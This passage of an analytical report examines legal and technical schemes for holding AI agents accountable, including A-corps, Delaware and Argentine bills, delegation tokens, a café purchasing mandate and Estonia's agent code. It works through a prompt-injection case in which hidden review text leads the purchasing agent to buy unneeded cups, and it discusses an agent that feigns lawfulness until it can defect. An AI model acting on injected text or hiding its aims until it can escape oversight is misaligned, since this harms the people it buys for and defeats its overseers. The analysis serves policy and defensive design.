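A national registry would record who owns each A-corp and the public keys for checking its managers' signatures. It could also publish what each agent may do. For example, an agent might be allowed to trade in only one class of asset and commit the A-corp to at most $10,000 until a fixed date. The counterparty's system would refuse any transaction outside those limits.

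This would solve a familiar problem in company law, where a customer often can't tell what a firm has privately told its salesperson not to do. But it might weaken the A-corp in negotiations, because a seller could look up the most the agent was allowed to pay.

Some businesses would demand registration anyway, since they want someone to sue if a deal goes wrong. Arbel and colleagues give four reasons that demand would not be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven vehicle never had a chance to check its credentials. An agent can present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers, prefer to deal anonymously. Others would rather not check, because checks cost money and ignorance may protect them from blame.

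They would therefore eventually require any agent that takes economically significant actions to do so through a registered A-corp, and require businesses to check that it does. A business that failed to check could share liability for harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and driving.

It is unclear how private the owner's identity would be. The article calls for changes of ownership to be on the public record, but it also compares the credential to a payment card, where the merchant doesn't learn who the holder is unless a legal process compels the bank to disclose it. That comparison fails if anyone can look up an A-corp's owner.

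### Delaware's artificial intelligence company

Two governments have proposed something similar. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) is a draft bill, dated 2 June, for an "artificial intelligence company" (AIC), which would be managed by an AI agent and have exactly one owner.

The owner could be an individual or a Delaware company, partnership or trust, although only organisations could apply during the trial period. The draft requires the company's registered agent, which receives legal papers for it, to have contact details for a human representative. Those details make the company reachable, but they don't provide the identifiable human owners that Arbel and colleagues want.

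The AIC alone would owe its debts. In return, the owner would have to keep it "adequately capitalized", with assets that exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount set by the Secretary of State. The owner would be liable for using the AIC to commit fraud or wilfully break the law, or for letting it do business that the owner knew or should have known was outside its stated purpose. If the AIC had too little capital when it caused harm, the owner would lose the draft's protection against claims that the AIC was merely the owner's instrument or agent.

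The owner must pay in more whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. This duty may go further than the drafters intended. Read literally, it would oblige the owner to fund a small AIC after a $2 million judgment against it, even though another clause frees the owner from the AIC's debts. The legislature or a court would have to decide which clause prevails.

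The draft also covers an agent's state of mind, which the AI Agent Accountability Act in Congress leaves unclear. The draft presumes that an agent knows whatever it stores or can derive from its training, and that it intended its acts and any consequences a prudent person would have foreseen. A court could then apply rules that depend on knowledge or intent without deciding whether software has either.

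Each trial could last up to 24 months within a 30-month programme, and an AIC could deal only with organisations, not individual consumers. The state could waive some regulations, but not criminal law, consumer protection law or civil damages. Applicants would have to show that they could switch the agent off, and the Secretary of State could suspend a trial and order the AIC dissolved. The scheme would rely on the owner's capital and a working shut-off, so it could function even if agents never responded to penalties.

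In July, Delaware's Secretary of State and the head of the company Norm Ai made the case for the state's plan to test a new legal entity for AI agents (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*). They argued that legal form creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach" (Fortune, 2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that the Secretary of State would run the scheme and the head of Norm Ai founded the firm building it. Under the draft, the Secretary of State would also chair the committee that heard appeals against suspensions she had ordered.

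The June draft has no sponsor or bill number. PYMNTS's *Delaware Proposes New Legal Framework for Autonomous Agents* still described the plan as a proposal in late July.

### Argentina's non-human corporation

Argentina's government sent its bill to Congress on 29 May 2026 as part of a wider company law reform, according to Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*. The bill was still before Congress in late August. Hadfield and colleagues describe it as a version of the A-corp, which humans own. The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026), however, reports that human shareholders would be optional, but a human would still have to answer for the company's debts.

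President Javier Milei calls these firms limited liability companies, so it matters how much of a firm's debt the human must pay. A person who had to pay all of it would get no protection from the firm, while one who owed only a fixed sum would keep most of that protection.

Milei defended the plan in *Legal personhood for AI companies* (Office of the President of Argentina, 2026), a reply to the historian Yuval Noah Harari. He argues that if AI-run firms are riskier than others, knowing which assets a victim can claim matters even more, and he prefers a claim on a company's assets to no protection at all. That is a low standard, because the victim could often sue the person or company that launched the agent, who may well have more money than the new firm.

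Milei also sees a contradiction in Harari's position. By his account, Harari worries that an AI may be reckless because it can't go to prison, but also says that an AI would treat bankruptcy as death and do anything to avoid it. Milei infers that AI firms would probably be more cautious than human executives and stay within the law. This holds only if obeying the law is the safest way to stay solvent. A firm about to fail may do better by hiding a loss or making a desperate bet, as human managers sometimes do.

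### Owners who hide behind the entity

Hadfield and colleagues warn that people might escape liability by shifting it to an agent that is a legal person. The bookkeeping firm from earlier shows how this could make a solvent operator judgment-proof. With ample assets and certain liability, the firm would hire the $40,000 reviewer, who cuts the yearly chance of a loss by four percentage points. But if it moves the payments business into an A-corp that holds $100,000, and the courts respect the separation, the most it can lose is $100,000. The reviewer then saves it only $4,000 a year, so it doesn't hire one.

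Arbel and colleagues nevertheless favour limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They argue that owners would still lose whatever they had invested. Courts could also make owners pay ("pierce the veil") if an A-corp had too little capital, mixed its money with theirs or served as a cover for fraud. Owners who ordered the wrongdoing, or who negligently created a harmful system, would remain liable for their own conduct. If these safeguards proved too weak, legislators could expand veil piercing or remove limited liability.

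A court might well decide that $100,000 is too little for a business that handles millions, but the clients would have to sue to find out. A minimum set in advance, as in Delaware's draft, is more certain, provided the amount reflects the harm the agent could do. According to the article, the need to register and capitalise each A-corp separately would discourage owners from creating thousands of them, but this also depends on the minimum being high enough.

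Strict liability can lead an operator to give up an agent that does more harm than good, as in the bookkeeping firm's case above. The article also argues that making a human pay for harm they could not practicably have prevented deters nothing, but this leaves out the operator's choice of whether to use the agent at all. If the firm ran the agent through an A-corp with $100,000, it would expect to lose only $5,000 a year, far less than the agent saves it, and would keep the agent running.

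### Agents that wait, and humans who lose control

An agent might obey the law only until it is strong enough to stop, a change AI safety researchers call a "treacherous turn". An A-corp could increase the danger by giving the agent a lawful way to build up money in the meantime.

Arbel and colleagues reply that a hostile agent would seek resources anyway, and that A-corps would lead it to seek them where the state can monitor and confiscate those resources. They argue that a steady lawful income would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps that profit from trade would have reason to resist a rogue agent. The tools these A-corps develop to monitor their own sub-agents could also help humans monitor the A-corps.

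These replies are most convincing while the agent is weaker than the state. During that time, however, a patient agent looks the same as an honest one, so monitoring its accounts may reveal nothing. Other A-corps may not resist it if most run on the same few models and share its goals. The article addresses the danger of uniform goals elsewhere, suggesting that voters could require developers to train models in different ways.

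The article also promises an answer on catastrophes caused by a single act, but its replies to objections don't include one. Confiscation would do little to deter an agent that can achieve its goal in one step and won't need money afterwards.

A slower danger is that A-corps come to own much of the economy and humans lose influence. Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation may go to a few AI companies. Governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money, and humans would keep the vote and could ban AI from critical sectors. Milei expects AI to make it easier to start a business, and so to produce many small firms instead of a few giants. But votes and taxes protect people only while governments can still act against the interests of their largest taxpayers, and the objection is that this ability would erode.

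### Whether existing law is enough

Courts have fined and dissolved ordinary companies for centuries, even though companies have no consciousness, morality or capacity to suffer. Some critics still reject in principle the idea of making AI agents answerable in law. *Milei's proposal for companies without human staff* (París, 2026) describes giving full legal personality to something without these qualities as a surrender of law to technology.

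Arbel and colleagues cite a more practical criticism from the legal scholar Lynn LoPucki. He would ban companies run by algorithms because he expects them to be most useful to criminals, and he fears the companies would move to whichever country regulates them least. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could make registration a condition of buying computing power or trading in American markets. That would put more pressure on businesses that need those markets than on criminals who can rent computers elsewhere.

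Hadfield and colleagues see some benefits in legal personhood for AI agents, such as letting customers sue an AI-run business for breach of contract, which might make them more willing to deal with it. But they doubt that personhood is necessary for accountability or that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks, because tort, property and company law can already make someone answer for an agent's actions.

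Existing law can do much of what an A-corp would do. A business can already put its agent's budget in an ordinary subsidiary, name a human director, and issue tokens that limit what each agent may spend. The subsidiary can own property that a court can seize. The A-corp would add compulsory registration, public permissions and a rule that the company answers for every act done with its certificate. A legislature could impose all three on ordinary companies that run agents, without deciding whether the agents have goals of their own.

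## The case for legal authority that machines check before each action

The wholesaler whose agent billed 6,000 customers had given it authority over one customer but access to all of them. The instruction and the software settings were separate, and nothing ensured that they matched. Supporters of machine-checked authority would put both into one signed record. The record would name the person or company responsible for the agent and list what the agent may do, and the system that receives the agent's request would refuse anything not on the list.

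Checking an agent's legal authority before each action would fix a weakness in liability and another in ordinary permissions. A supplier that takes an order from an unfamiliar agent can't tell whether the buyer will later disown it, and liability law settles the question only after a dispute. Permissions are usually stored in the buyer's systems, where the supplier can't see them. If both sides can check the same limits before a deal, the supplier knows which orders it can enforce and the buyer knows the most it may have to pay.

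### Authenticated delegation

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) sets out a basic design that is meant to let a service verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular user, and that the user has permitted the agent's action.

The design extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two protocols that already handle many logins on the web. OAuth lets a person give one service limited access to another, so that a calendar can read flight times from an airline's website, for example. OpenID Connect adds a signed statement about who the person is. South and colleagues would use three tokens:

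- The user's ID token identifies the person, as it does in an everyday login.
- The agent's ID token identifies the agent, and may also describe its abilities, its limitations and its links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token, which the user signs, authorises that agent to act for that user. It refers to the other two tokens and contains the limits, together with an expiry time or an address where a service can check for revocation. It may also give an address for logs.

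South and colleagues argue that the limits people now place on agents are one-sided. An operator can write a strict prompt or block some websites, but the service the agent uses isn't told about these limits. In their example, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, and the portal opens the full patient records, including a specialist's video assessment. The agent can process only text, so it suggests a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had been told that the agent could process only text, it could have asked a person to review the video.

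Ordinary software must also be able to apply the limits. A user might forbid an agent to reveal "sensitive data", but that phrase means different things in different contexts, and an attacker may persuade a language model to read it narrowly. South and colleagues therefore rely mainly on rules about resources such as files, databases and web addresses, which a conventional program can enforce. As in Progent, a language model may draft the rules for the user to review. South and colleagues leave the question of how reliably models draft such rules to later work, and they accept that a user may miss a subtle error in a long policy.

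An agent may also pass work to another company's agent. The second agent would translate the first one's limits into rules for its own systems, such as read-only access to two columns of a database. The user or the first agent would approve this translation, and the second agent would return a receipt for what it did. This could help with the chains of companies that are hard to trace, if every company in the chain takes part.

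### A purchasing agent and its mandate

A chain of cafés wants an agent to reorder its supplies. The agent may buy from a coffee roaster, a dairy and a packaging firm, for up to €2,000 an order and €10,000 a month, from 1 January until 31 March.

To issue the mandate, the manager logs in to an identity provider, registers the agent and signs a delegation token that contains these limits. When the cafés run low on coffee, the agent presents the token to the roaster with a signed order. The roaster's system verifies the signatures and makes sure that the manager hasn't revoked the mandate. It then accepts the order only if

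*s* ∈ {roaster, dairy, packaging firm}, *a* ≤ 2,000, *m* + *a* ≤ 10,000 and *t* ≤ 31 March

Here *s* is the supplier, *a* the order amount in euros, *m* what the agent has already spent that month, and *t* the date. The table shows six orders from the second half of January.

| Order | Already spent that month | Result |
|---|---|---|
| €1,600 from the roaster | €5,200 | Accepted |
| €2,400 from the packaging firm | €6,800 | Refused, above the order limit |
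| €700 from a bakery | €6,800 | Refused, not a named supplier |
| €1,900 from the packaging firm, after an attacker has manipulated the agent | €6,800 | Accepted |
| €1,500 from the dairy | €8,700 | Refused, above the monthly limit |
| €200 from the dairy, after the manager has revoked the mandate | €8,700 | Refused |

The agent tried to spend €2,400 because the packaging firm offered a discount on large orders. Because the purchase was refused, there is no contract, no delivery and nothing to sue over. The firm's system gives the reason, and the agent can ask the manager to approve the purchase herself. But it could instead place two orders for €1,200, each of which would satisfy the rule. If the manager wants to see every large purchase, she has to add a daily limit for each supplier.

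The order for €1,900 is harder. An attacker has posted a product review on the packaging firm's website with hidden text telling purchasing agents that the manufacturer has recalled the usual cups and that they should buy a more expensive kind. The agent acts on this text and orders €1,900 of cups that the cafés don't need. The supplier, amount, monthly total and date are all within the mandate, so the packaging firm accepts the order and ships the cups. The order also uses up part of the month's budget, so the dairy later refuses a sensible order for milk.

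### Settling the €1,900

When the café chain refuses to pay, the packaging firm can produce the signed order, the mandate and a log showing that the mandate was in force, so the two companies don't have to argue about who placed the order or whether the agent had authority to spend €1,900. They still disagree about who should bear the cost of the manipulation, which can't be determined from a token.

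Under agency law's doctrine of "apparent authority", which South and colleagues discuss, a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority for it, even if the principal never gave it. Verifiable delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine, because the outsider could check the authority directly. In the cafés' case, that probably favours an innocent packaging firm. The chain would have to pay and then try to recover the money from the attacker, or perhaps from the agent's developer. If the packaging firm had planted the text itself, the chain would have a much better defence, but would need a log of what the agent read to use it.

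The check can also change who bears the loss in a dispute. South and colleagues point to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. If two parties agree on a security procedure and one misses an error because it didn't follow the procedure, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of that error. Under a rule like this, a packaging firm that skipped the check and shipped the €2,400 order of cups might not be able to make the chain pay for it, so the firm has its own reason to check the limit.

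The manager revokes the mandate when the cups arrive. Any supplier that checks the mandate's current status will then refuse the agent's next order, but revocation doesn't cancel the order for the cups.

The mandate also caps the cost of these orders. If the attacker controlled every order from 1 January and nobody noticed, the chain could owe €10,000 a month, or €30,000 by the end of March. A chain with €50,000 in the bank could pay that. If the small bookkeeping firm's mandate had been for less than its assets, the firm would likewise not have become judgment-proof. An insurer would find it easier to price a risk with a stated maximum. Blycha and colleagues make the related argument that strict liability for agents would discourage their use unless operators had a practical way to manage and insure the exposure. But a spending limit caps only losses measured by the order price, and would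 not cap the damage if the agent sent the staff's payroll records to a stranger.

### Payment mandates and the monthly total

Each supplier can check the €2,000 limit by itself, but it normally sees only its own orders. If all three counted only their own sales against the monthly limit, the agent could spend €30,000 in January. Somebody therefore has to keep a shared total and update it before the next order goes through.

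Simultaneous orders can also exceed the limit even if each passes the check on its own. If the agent has spent €7,200 and sends €1,500 orders to the roaster and the dairy at the same moment, both may look up the total, find €7,200 and accept, bringing the month's spending to €10,200. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves the money first. The first order would raise the total to €8,700, the second would then fail, and only the successful order would receive a single-use credential. The protocol would also look up the agent's authority in the same company record that governs employees, which could stop a manager who may spend €5,000 a month from giving an agent €10,000 to spend.

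A bank or payment network is well placed to keep the total because it can see payments to all three suppliers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, already records a user's authorisation in signed mandates. *Provable Authority* says that AP2 ties each mandate to the contents of the transaction with a hash, a short code computed from the text, which changes if the text does, and that AP2 also confirms the key involved and returns a receipt. The manipulated order for the cups would still have a correct hash, because the attacker misled the agent before it wrote the order.

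A valid mandate can also be used twice if two systems receive it at the same time. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues that prevents such replays by adding single-use enforcement to AP2 and tying each mandate to the context in which the agent uses it. Among other industry schemes, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants, and a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe standardises how agents check out.

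None of this settles where the café chain should bring its complaint about the cups. The American Arbitration Association has launched a Legal Context Protocol with Google, IBM and others, meant to let agents read a deal's terms, its governing law and how disputes will be handled, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The company Proof has released x401, which lets a service ask for proof of who authorised an agent. The association resolves disputes and Proof verifies identities, so each is promoting demand for its own services. Still, it would be cheaper for the cafés and the packaging firm to agree on a forum before the order than after it.

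### Estonia's agent code

Estonia proposed something close to this arrangement as a public service. In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed digital identities that would let AI agents act for people, companies and organisations within defined limits, according to the Estonian government's *Prime Minister Michal*. ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents* (2026) reported that a user could restrict an agent to viewing data, preparing a document, drawing up a payment or acting within a fixed monetary limit. The aim was to spare people from giving an AI assistant access to everything.

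The plan shrank over the following months. The attorney Peeter P. Mõtsküla wrote that agents "need collars, not passports". By September, Anni Lehari, who leads the state's project on agents, was telling ERR News that agents would not get personal identification codes and that the announcement had been a communications tactic. She said the important thing was being able to link an agent to the person it acts for, who would remain responsible.

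The October draft would let people register an additional "agent code" in a central database, where a service could look up whose agent it was dealing with. Only private individuals could register an agent, and only one each. The initial plan also included people with several agents and companies, but both would have to wait, so the café chain could not have registered its purchasing agent.

The ministry gave other bodies 12 days to comment, according to Äripäev's *Vahtras tahab AI-agentide eelnõuga kiiresti edasi liikuda, kriitikud tõmbavad pidurit* (2026). No ministry approved the draft by the deadline. Cybernetica sent 11 pages of criticism, calling the text contradictory and its adoption dangerous. Estonians prove who they are online with an ID card or a phone-based equivalent, protected by PIN codes. Arne Ansper, Cybernetica's development manager, told ERR News that an agent would need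 an equally strong tool for authentication and signing. He thinks registration achieves nothing without one. If people gave all their authorisations to an agent with a weaker tool, the whole system would become less secure.

The objection is sound, because anyone who had seen the café chain's agent code could copy it into an order to the dairy. The signature in the purchasing example prevents this, but the draft did not provide for one.

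Liina Vahtras, the minister responsible, replied that technical work was going on in parallel and that she wanted the law changed first so that it wouldn't hold up a solution later. Registration would be voluntary, and if giving agents their own means of authentication and signing proved too difficult or expensive, the state could drop the idea at little cost. Her reply answers the complaint about burdens better than the complaint about security, because a voluntary code can still do harm if services start to trust it before a secure signature backs it. But doing nothing also has risks. One of Estonia's e-residents has openly described using Claude to manage his bank accounts and deal with the tax authority, supplying only an occasional code himself.

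Other critics raised problems that better authentication would not solve. The Estonian Association of Information Technology and Telecommunications wanted it to be clear that a person who tells an agent to file company data with the statistics office remains responsible for the filing. According to Kivipuur's opinion piece *kas loovutame oma isiku- ja tahtevabaduse algoritmidele?*, the Competition Authority objected that nobody had assessed the economic risks and benefits of the codes. The piece calls the whole experiment a waste of public money.

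*Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet approved a bill on 12 November that would add the agent code to the Public Information Act. According to the business newspaper Деловые ведомости, the bill aims to show whether a person or an agent has acted, link the action to a specific person, and ensure that agents' actions are safe and under control. A code can help with the first two aims, but the third depends on limits that some system enforces. It is unclear whether the approved bill provides any such limits or meets Cybernetica's objection.

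Those limits may come from separate work. An Estonian working group argues that they belong in the systems that receive an agent's actions, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Kratt Nation paper puts the AI agent’s leash in the receiving system*. Estonia has about 800 direct public services, and Lehari says the state has neither an overview of AI use in them nor a secure way to allow it. His project will test permission checks and evidence of agents' actions on one public service. *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, the project description from the state information authority (RIA), lists a budget of €1 million and an end date of April 2028. The law could therefore be in force well before anyone knows whether the checks work.

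### Putting the law itself into the check

The café chain's mandate contains only the chain's own limits. Blycha and colleagues want the check to include the law too. Under their Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), an organisation registers its agent as a "legal object" tied to one or more people or companies. The agent is cryptographically linked to a "smart legal instrument", a legal document with clauses that software evaluates when the agent acts.

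The instrument can include a "legal context clause", which brings in the legislation, regulations and court decisions in force when the agent acts. If the government banned a paper cup coating on Tuesday, the agent's order for cups with that coating would fail on Wednesday, even though the manager had not changed the mandate. An ordinary permission would allow the order until somebody updated the permission.

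AULA addresses a gap in existing protocols, which can't show whether the person who granted an agent's authority was entitled to do so. But it depends on someone correctly turning the ban into a clause overnight. Some clauses, such as price limits, are deterministic, meaning they always give the same answer for the same facts. Others need "semantic evaluation" of what words mean. If a language model did that evaluation, an attacker might be able to mislead it, as in the case of the cups.

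Blycha and colleagues say AULA's limits include drafting, participants outside the framework, and common law liability that remains whatever the instrument contains. They have yet to settle who would govern the registry, or to provide a formal specification, a threat model and empirical validation. They have not shown that AULA prevents harm or that companies could run it at a reasonable cost. They also designed the architecture they recommend, so they have an interest in its adoption. They predict that economies will probably become unstable if states don't adopt legal and technical constraints of this general kind, a forecast that goes far beyond the evidence for their own version.

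### A right to send an agent

US Senator Mark Warner has approached the subject through competition policy. His AI AGENT Act, which is separate from Hawley and Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act, would give people a "right of delegation" on large online platforms. For example, an Amazon customer could send an agent of her choice to shop there. Warner released a draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill on 21 July, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

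Senator Warner's draft bill has many of the parts of machine-checked authority. The June draft defines a "custodial user agent" as one that a user has expressly authorised, with a limited scope that the user can revoke (Goodman, 2026, *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*). The agent could not pass its authority to another agent without the user's express permission. It would also have to show the websites it uses that it is validly authorised, according to *AI AGENT Act*, a summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner.

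Companies that provide these agents would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which could remove those that broke the rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. NIST would identify or develop open protocols for verifying an agent's identity and for granting and withdrawing limited authority. Agents would also have to keep auditable records in real time. A platform could set security conditions and shut out malicious agents. It would have to report refusals to the FTC, which would stop it from using security as an excuse to exclude a competitor's agent.

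In the June draft, the duty to give access applied only to platforms with at least 50 million US customers or subscribers, so it wouldn't reach the cafés' roaster. More importantly, the bill doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or who bears the loss if an authenticated agent makes a mistake. Davis Wright Tremaine's example is a user who asks for a good hotel in New York and gets one that costs far more than expected. The agent has a registered provider and a valid authorisation, but the bill doesn't determine whether the user, the hotel, the platform or the provider should pay. The €1,900 of cups would raise the same question.

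The bill also requires agents to be loyal to their users, and Goodman thinks verifying this is a very hard technical problem. A platform can check that an agent is registered and that the price is below a limit, but it can't easily check that the agent chose the hotel for the user's benefit. On 21 July, Congress had only the bill's text to consider, and the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee.

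### A rule about persons

Some rules depend on who a person is as well as what the agent does. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, after a report that someone had bypassed a safeguard. Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

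The order concerned people's access to models, but the same problem would arise if a government barred certain people from using agents for some task. A service can apply such a rule selectively only if each agent's credential is linked to a verified fact about its principal. If credentials had confirmed users' nationality, Anthropic could have refused some users and kept serving the rest. Users might not have to reveal their names. South and colleagues suggest the W3C's Verifiable Credentials, a standard for signed digital statements that can disclose one fact and withhold the others.

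Such checks also have drawbacks. Anthropic would have needed every user, including those the order didn't concern, to obtain a credential in advance, and a foreign national could still have borrowed an American's account. The checks would also make such orders much easier to issue. When a government knows that a restriction on foreigners will shut out its own citizens for 18 days, it has a reason to keep the restriction short or not to impose it. An order that removes only foreigners provokes less opposition at home, and the people it affects may have little chance to challenge the evidence behind it.

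### Law that doesn't fit into code

The furniture maker's payment rule couldn't determine whether the company was insolvent, and a mandate has the same weakness. A purchasing agent could stay within every limit in its mandate while helping the cafés fix prices with a competitor. No receiving system would have the evidence and arguments needed to decide whether the purchasing agent's messages to the competitor's agent amounted to an agreement.

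South and colleagues propose checking the parts that software can decide and treating broader instructions as guidance. For the café chain, the mandate would contain the supplier list, the amounts and the date, while the duty to buy sensibly would be left to the manager and the courts. This division is reasonable, but the machine checks cover only some of the agent's legal duties. A manager who assumes that every accepted purchase is lawful would be worse off than one with no check at all.

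Exact rules also go out of date. If the price of the usual coffee order rises from €1,950 to €2,050, the roaster refuses it and the cafés may run out by Saturday. If the dairy changes its company name after a merger, the agent may lose its milk supplier. South and colleagues call a related problem contextual drift, where old instructions no longer fit the current task. The manager can raise the limits, but she will be tempted to set them so high that she never has to change them again, and then they will rarely stop anything.

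The parties' conduct can also contradict the code. If the manager had phoned the packaging firm every month to approve orders above €2,000, a court might decide that the firm could reasonably rely on that practice, whatever the token contained. A mandate gives the parties better evidence of their agreement, but they can still change that agreement.

### A register worth attacking

A system that records every agent's authority would attract thieves and spies. In South and colleagues' design, identity providers see the agents' logins and could build a profile of each user across many services, which the researchers call a potential single point of surveillance. Pairwise pseudonymous identifiers would hide some of this information but add complexity. A thief who could issue mandates would be more dangerous than one who could only read them, since suppliers would accept forged orders as genuine.

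One response is to let the agent carry a signed credential that a supplier can verify without contacting a central service. This works for the supplier list, the order limit and the expiry date, but not for the monthly total or prompt revocation, which depend on information that changes after the manager signs. The café chain could instead keep the total below €10,000 without a shared record by giving each supplier a separate monthly limit of €3,333. But if the cafés needed €5,000 of coffee in March and hardly any packaging, the agent couldn't spend the unused packaging money on coffee.

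Outages create a similar choice. If the service that keeps the total fails for a day, suppliers can refuse every order, but the cafés may run out of milk. If suppliers accept orders without the check, an attacker who wants to exceed the limit has a reason to knock the service offline. A sensible compromise might be to accept regular orders of up to €200 during an outage, with a cap on each supplier's total, and hold the rest.

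### Agents and sellers outside the scheme

A mandate constrains an agent only where someone checks it. South and colleagues acknowledge that when an outside service has to enforce the limits, that service's reliability becomes a critical point of failure. The bakery in the table refused the agent because its system read the mandate and did not find the bakery's name. Most bakeries have no such system. If the agent also had the company's credit card number, it could buy €700 of cakes from a website.

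The café chain can reduce this problem by giving the agent a payment mandate that the bank enforces, instead of a card or bank password. The bank would then refuse to pay the bakery, even though the bakery had never heard of mandates. It is also easier to persuade one bank to check mandates than to persuade every supplier. The problem remains with sellers who deliver first and invoice later, since the chain may owe the money before the bank sees a payment.

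Technical standards may help more sellers join. In July, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, started a group on identity for humans and agents, backed by 54 governments. As Biometric Update points out, standards can define how to authenticate an agent but can't oblige anyone to do it. A law like the American rule on agreed security procedures gives businesses a reason to authenticate agents, because a seller that skips the check may not be able to enforce the sale.

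Like an agent ID, a mandate doesn't stop a break-in. If the purchasing agent hacked the packaging firm's ordering system and wrote a €5,000 order straight into its database, no software would compare the order with the mandate's limits. The mandate could help the café chain show that it had never authorised the order, but a court might still hold the chain responsible for running an agent that broke in.

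## Whether being traceable changes conduct

The case for legal responsibility assumes that operators take more care when they expect someone to trace harm to them and make them pay. Registries for AI agents are too new to show whether this happens. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, a review of research on AI safeguards, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) looked at digital identities for agents, identifiers for single instances, and permissions with auditable logs. They judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether these would be effective or practical at scale. They said real deployments would have to solve problems of cost, integration with existing systems and resistance to tampering.

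The schemes announced since then, in China, Estonia and elsewhere, have had little time to produce results. Older rules that made people and companies easier to trace offer more evidence, although none covered software that acts on its own.

| Rule | Who had to identify themselves | To whom | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's real-name law for online comments (2007) | People who posted on large websites | The website, which could still show readers a nickname | Up to three years in prison, or a fine of up to 20 million won (about $20,000), for online libel |
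| China's rules for .cn web addresses (2009) | Anyone who registered an address | The company that sold it | No address without valid papers |
| International standards on shell companies | The real owner of a new company | The firm that set it up | Police could find the owner behind a suspicious payment |

### Commenters in South Korea

According to *Real Names and Responsible Speech*, a 2004 South Korean law required users to submit their national identification number before posting on election websites. In July 2007 the rule was extended to all 37 sites with more than 300,000 visitors a day. A lower threshold raised the number of sites to 153 in 2009.

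In *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, Cho and Kim (2012) compared political discussion boards on two large sites, a portal where readers saw only nicknames and a newspaper site that had displayed real names even before the law. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words in the 60 days before and after the law took effect, and did the same for the summer of 2006, when nothing had changed.

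| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Portal with nicknames, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Portal with nicknames, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Newspaper with real names, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Newspaper with real names, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the portal, the share fell by more than a quarter in 2007 but had risen the summer before. It hardly changed on the newspaper's board, where everyone could already see who was writing. This is roughly what one would expect if people swear less when someone can trace them. Other measures on the portal also improved. The proportion of posts containing swear words fell from 5.58% in the six months before the law to 3.26% in the six months after, and the proportion with slanderous expressions fell from 31.19% to 22.73% over the 60 days.

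The results for individual users are much less encouraging. Cho and Kim identified 199 people who had sworn on the portal in the month before the law, and 31.7% of them swore again in the month after it. Among 378 comparable users in 2006, the figure was 30.2%. Users who had posted only once became less likely to swear again, but the most active users became more likely to.

The portal may have become more polite partly because different people were posting. Of everyone who posted in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the following month, compared with 37% in 2006. Some abusive users may have left, perhaps for smaller sites that the law didn't cover, but the study did not follow them.

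It is also unclear how much more traceable the law made people. Most large Korean sites already checked identity numbers when users signed up, so existing members had nothing new to do in July 2007. For them, the law may mainly have been a reminder that the authorities could find them.

Findings from other studies conflict. Woo, Nah and Choi (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Effect of the Real-Name System on Internet Bulletin Boards*, found that posts, comments and participants all fell after the rule and that people deleted more of what they had written. But, as Cho and Kim point out, they covered only the ten days before and after the change. Cho and Kwon (2015), in *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, used a large set of comments on political news and found that compulsory verification increased abuse. Abuse fell where people chose to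 reveal something about themselves, though people who do so may be politer anyway.

Malicious comments fell by only 0.9%, according to a study by the Korean regulator itself, cited by Poynter (2012). Poynter also reports that hackers flooded Korean sites, presumably to steal the identities the sites now held. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule on 23 August 2012, according to Global Voices. After the ruling, most websites could no longer collect identity numbers, but mobile phone companies still required them, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2013*.

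The Korean law had two advantages that many agent registries will lack. Sites checked each name against a national number, and the threatened penalty included prison. Even so, the clearest improvement was on a single website, and people who had sworn there before the law were about as likely to swear again as similar users had been a year earlier.

### Spammers who moved to Russia

Spammers need a constant supply of new web addresses because mail filters block the old ones. In 2007 and 2008, a .cn address cost one yuan, or 10 to 15 US cents, and buyers had to show very little. On 14 December 2009, the domain's administrator, CNNIC, began requiring paper documents and checking them. It also restricted registrations by individuals and by customers of foreign sellers.

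In *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), Liu, Levchenko and colleagues tracked the web addresses in three streams of spam from November 2009 to March 2010, and looked up the registration dates of 1,000 of them. New spam addresses under .cn almost vanished within days. By mid-January, spammers were registering as many addresses under .ru, Russia's domain, as they had under .cn. They kept using their existing .cn addresses for about six weeks, then switched to .ru within a week. The total amount of spam did not change.

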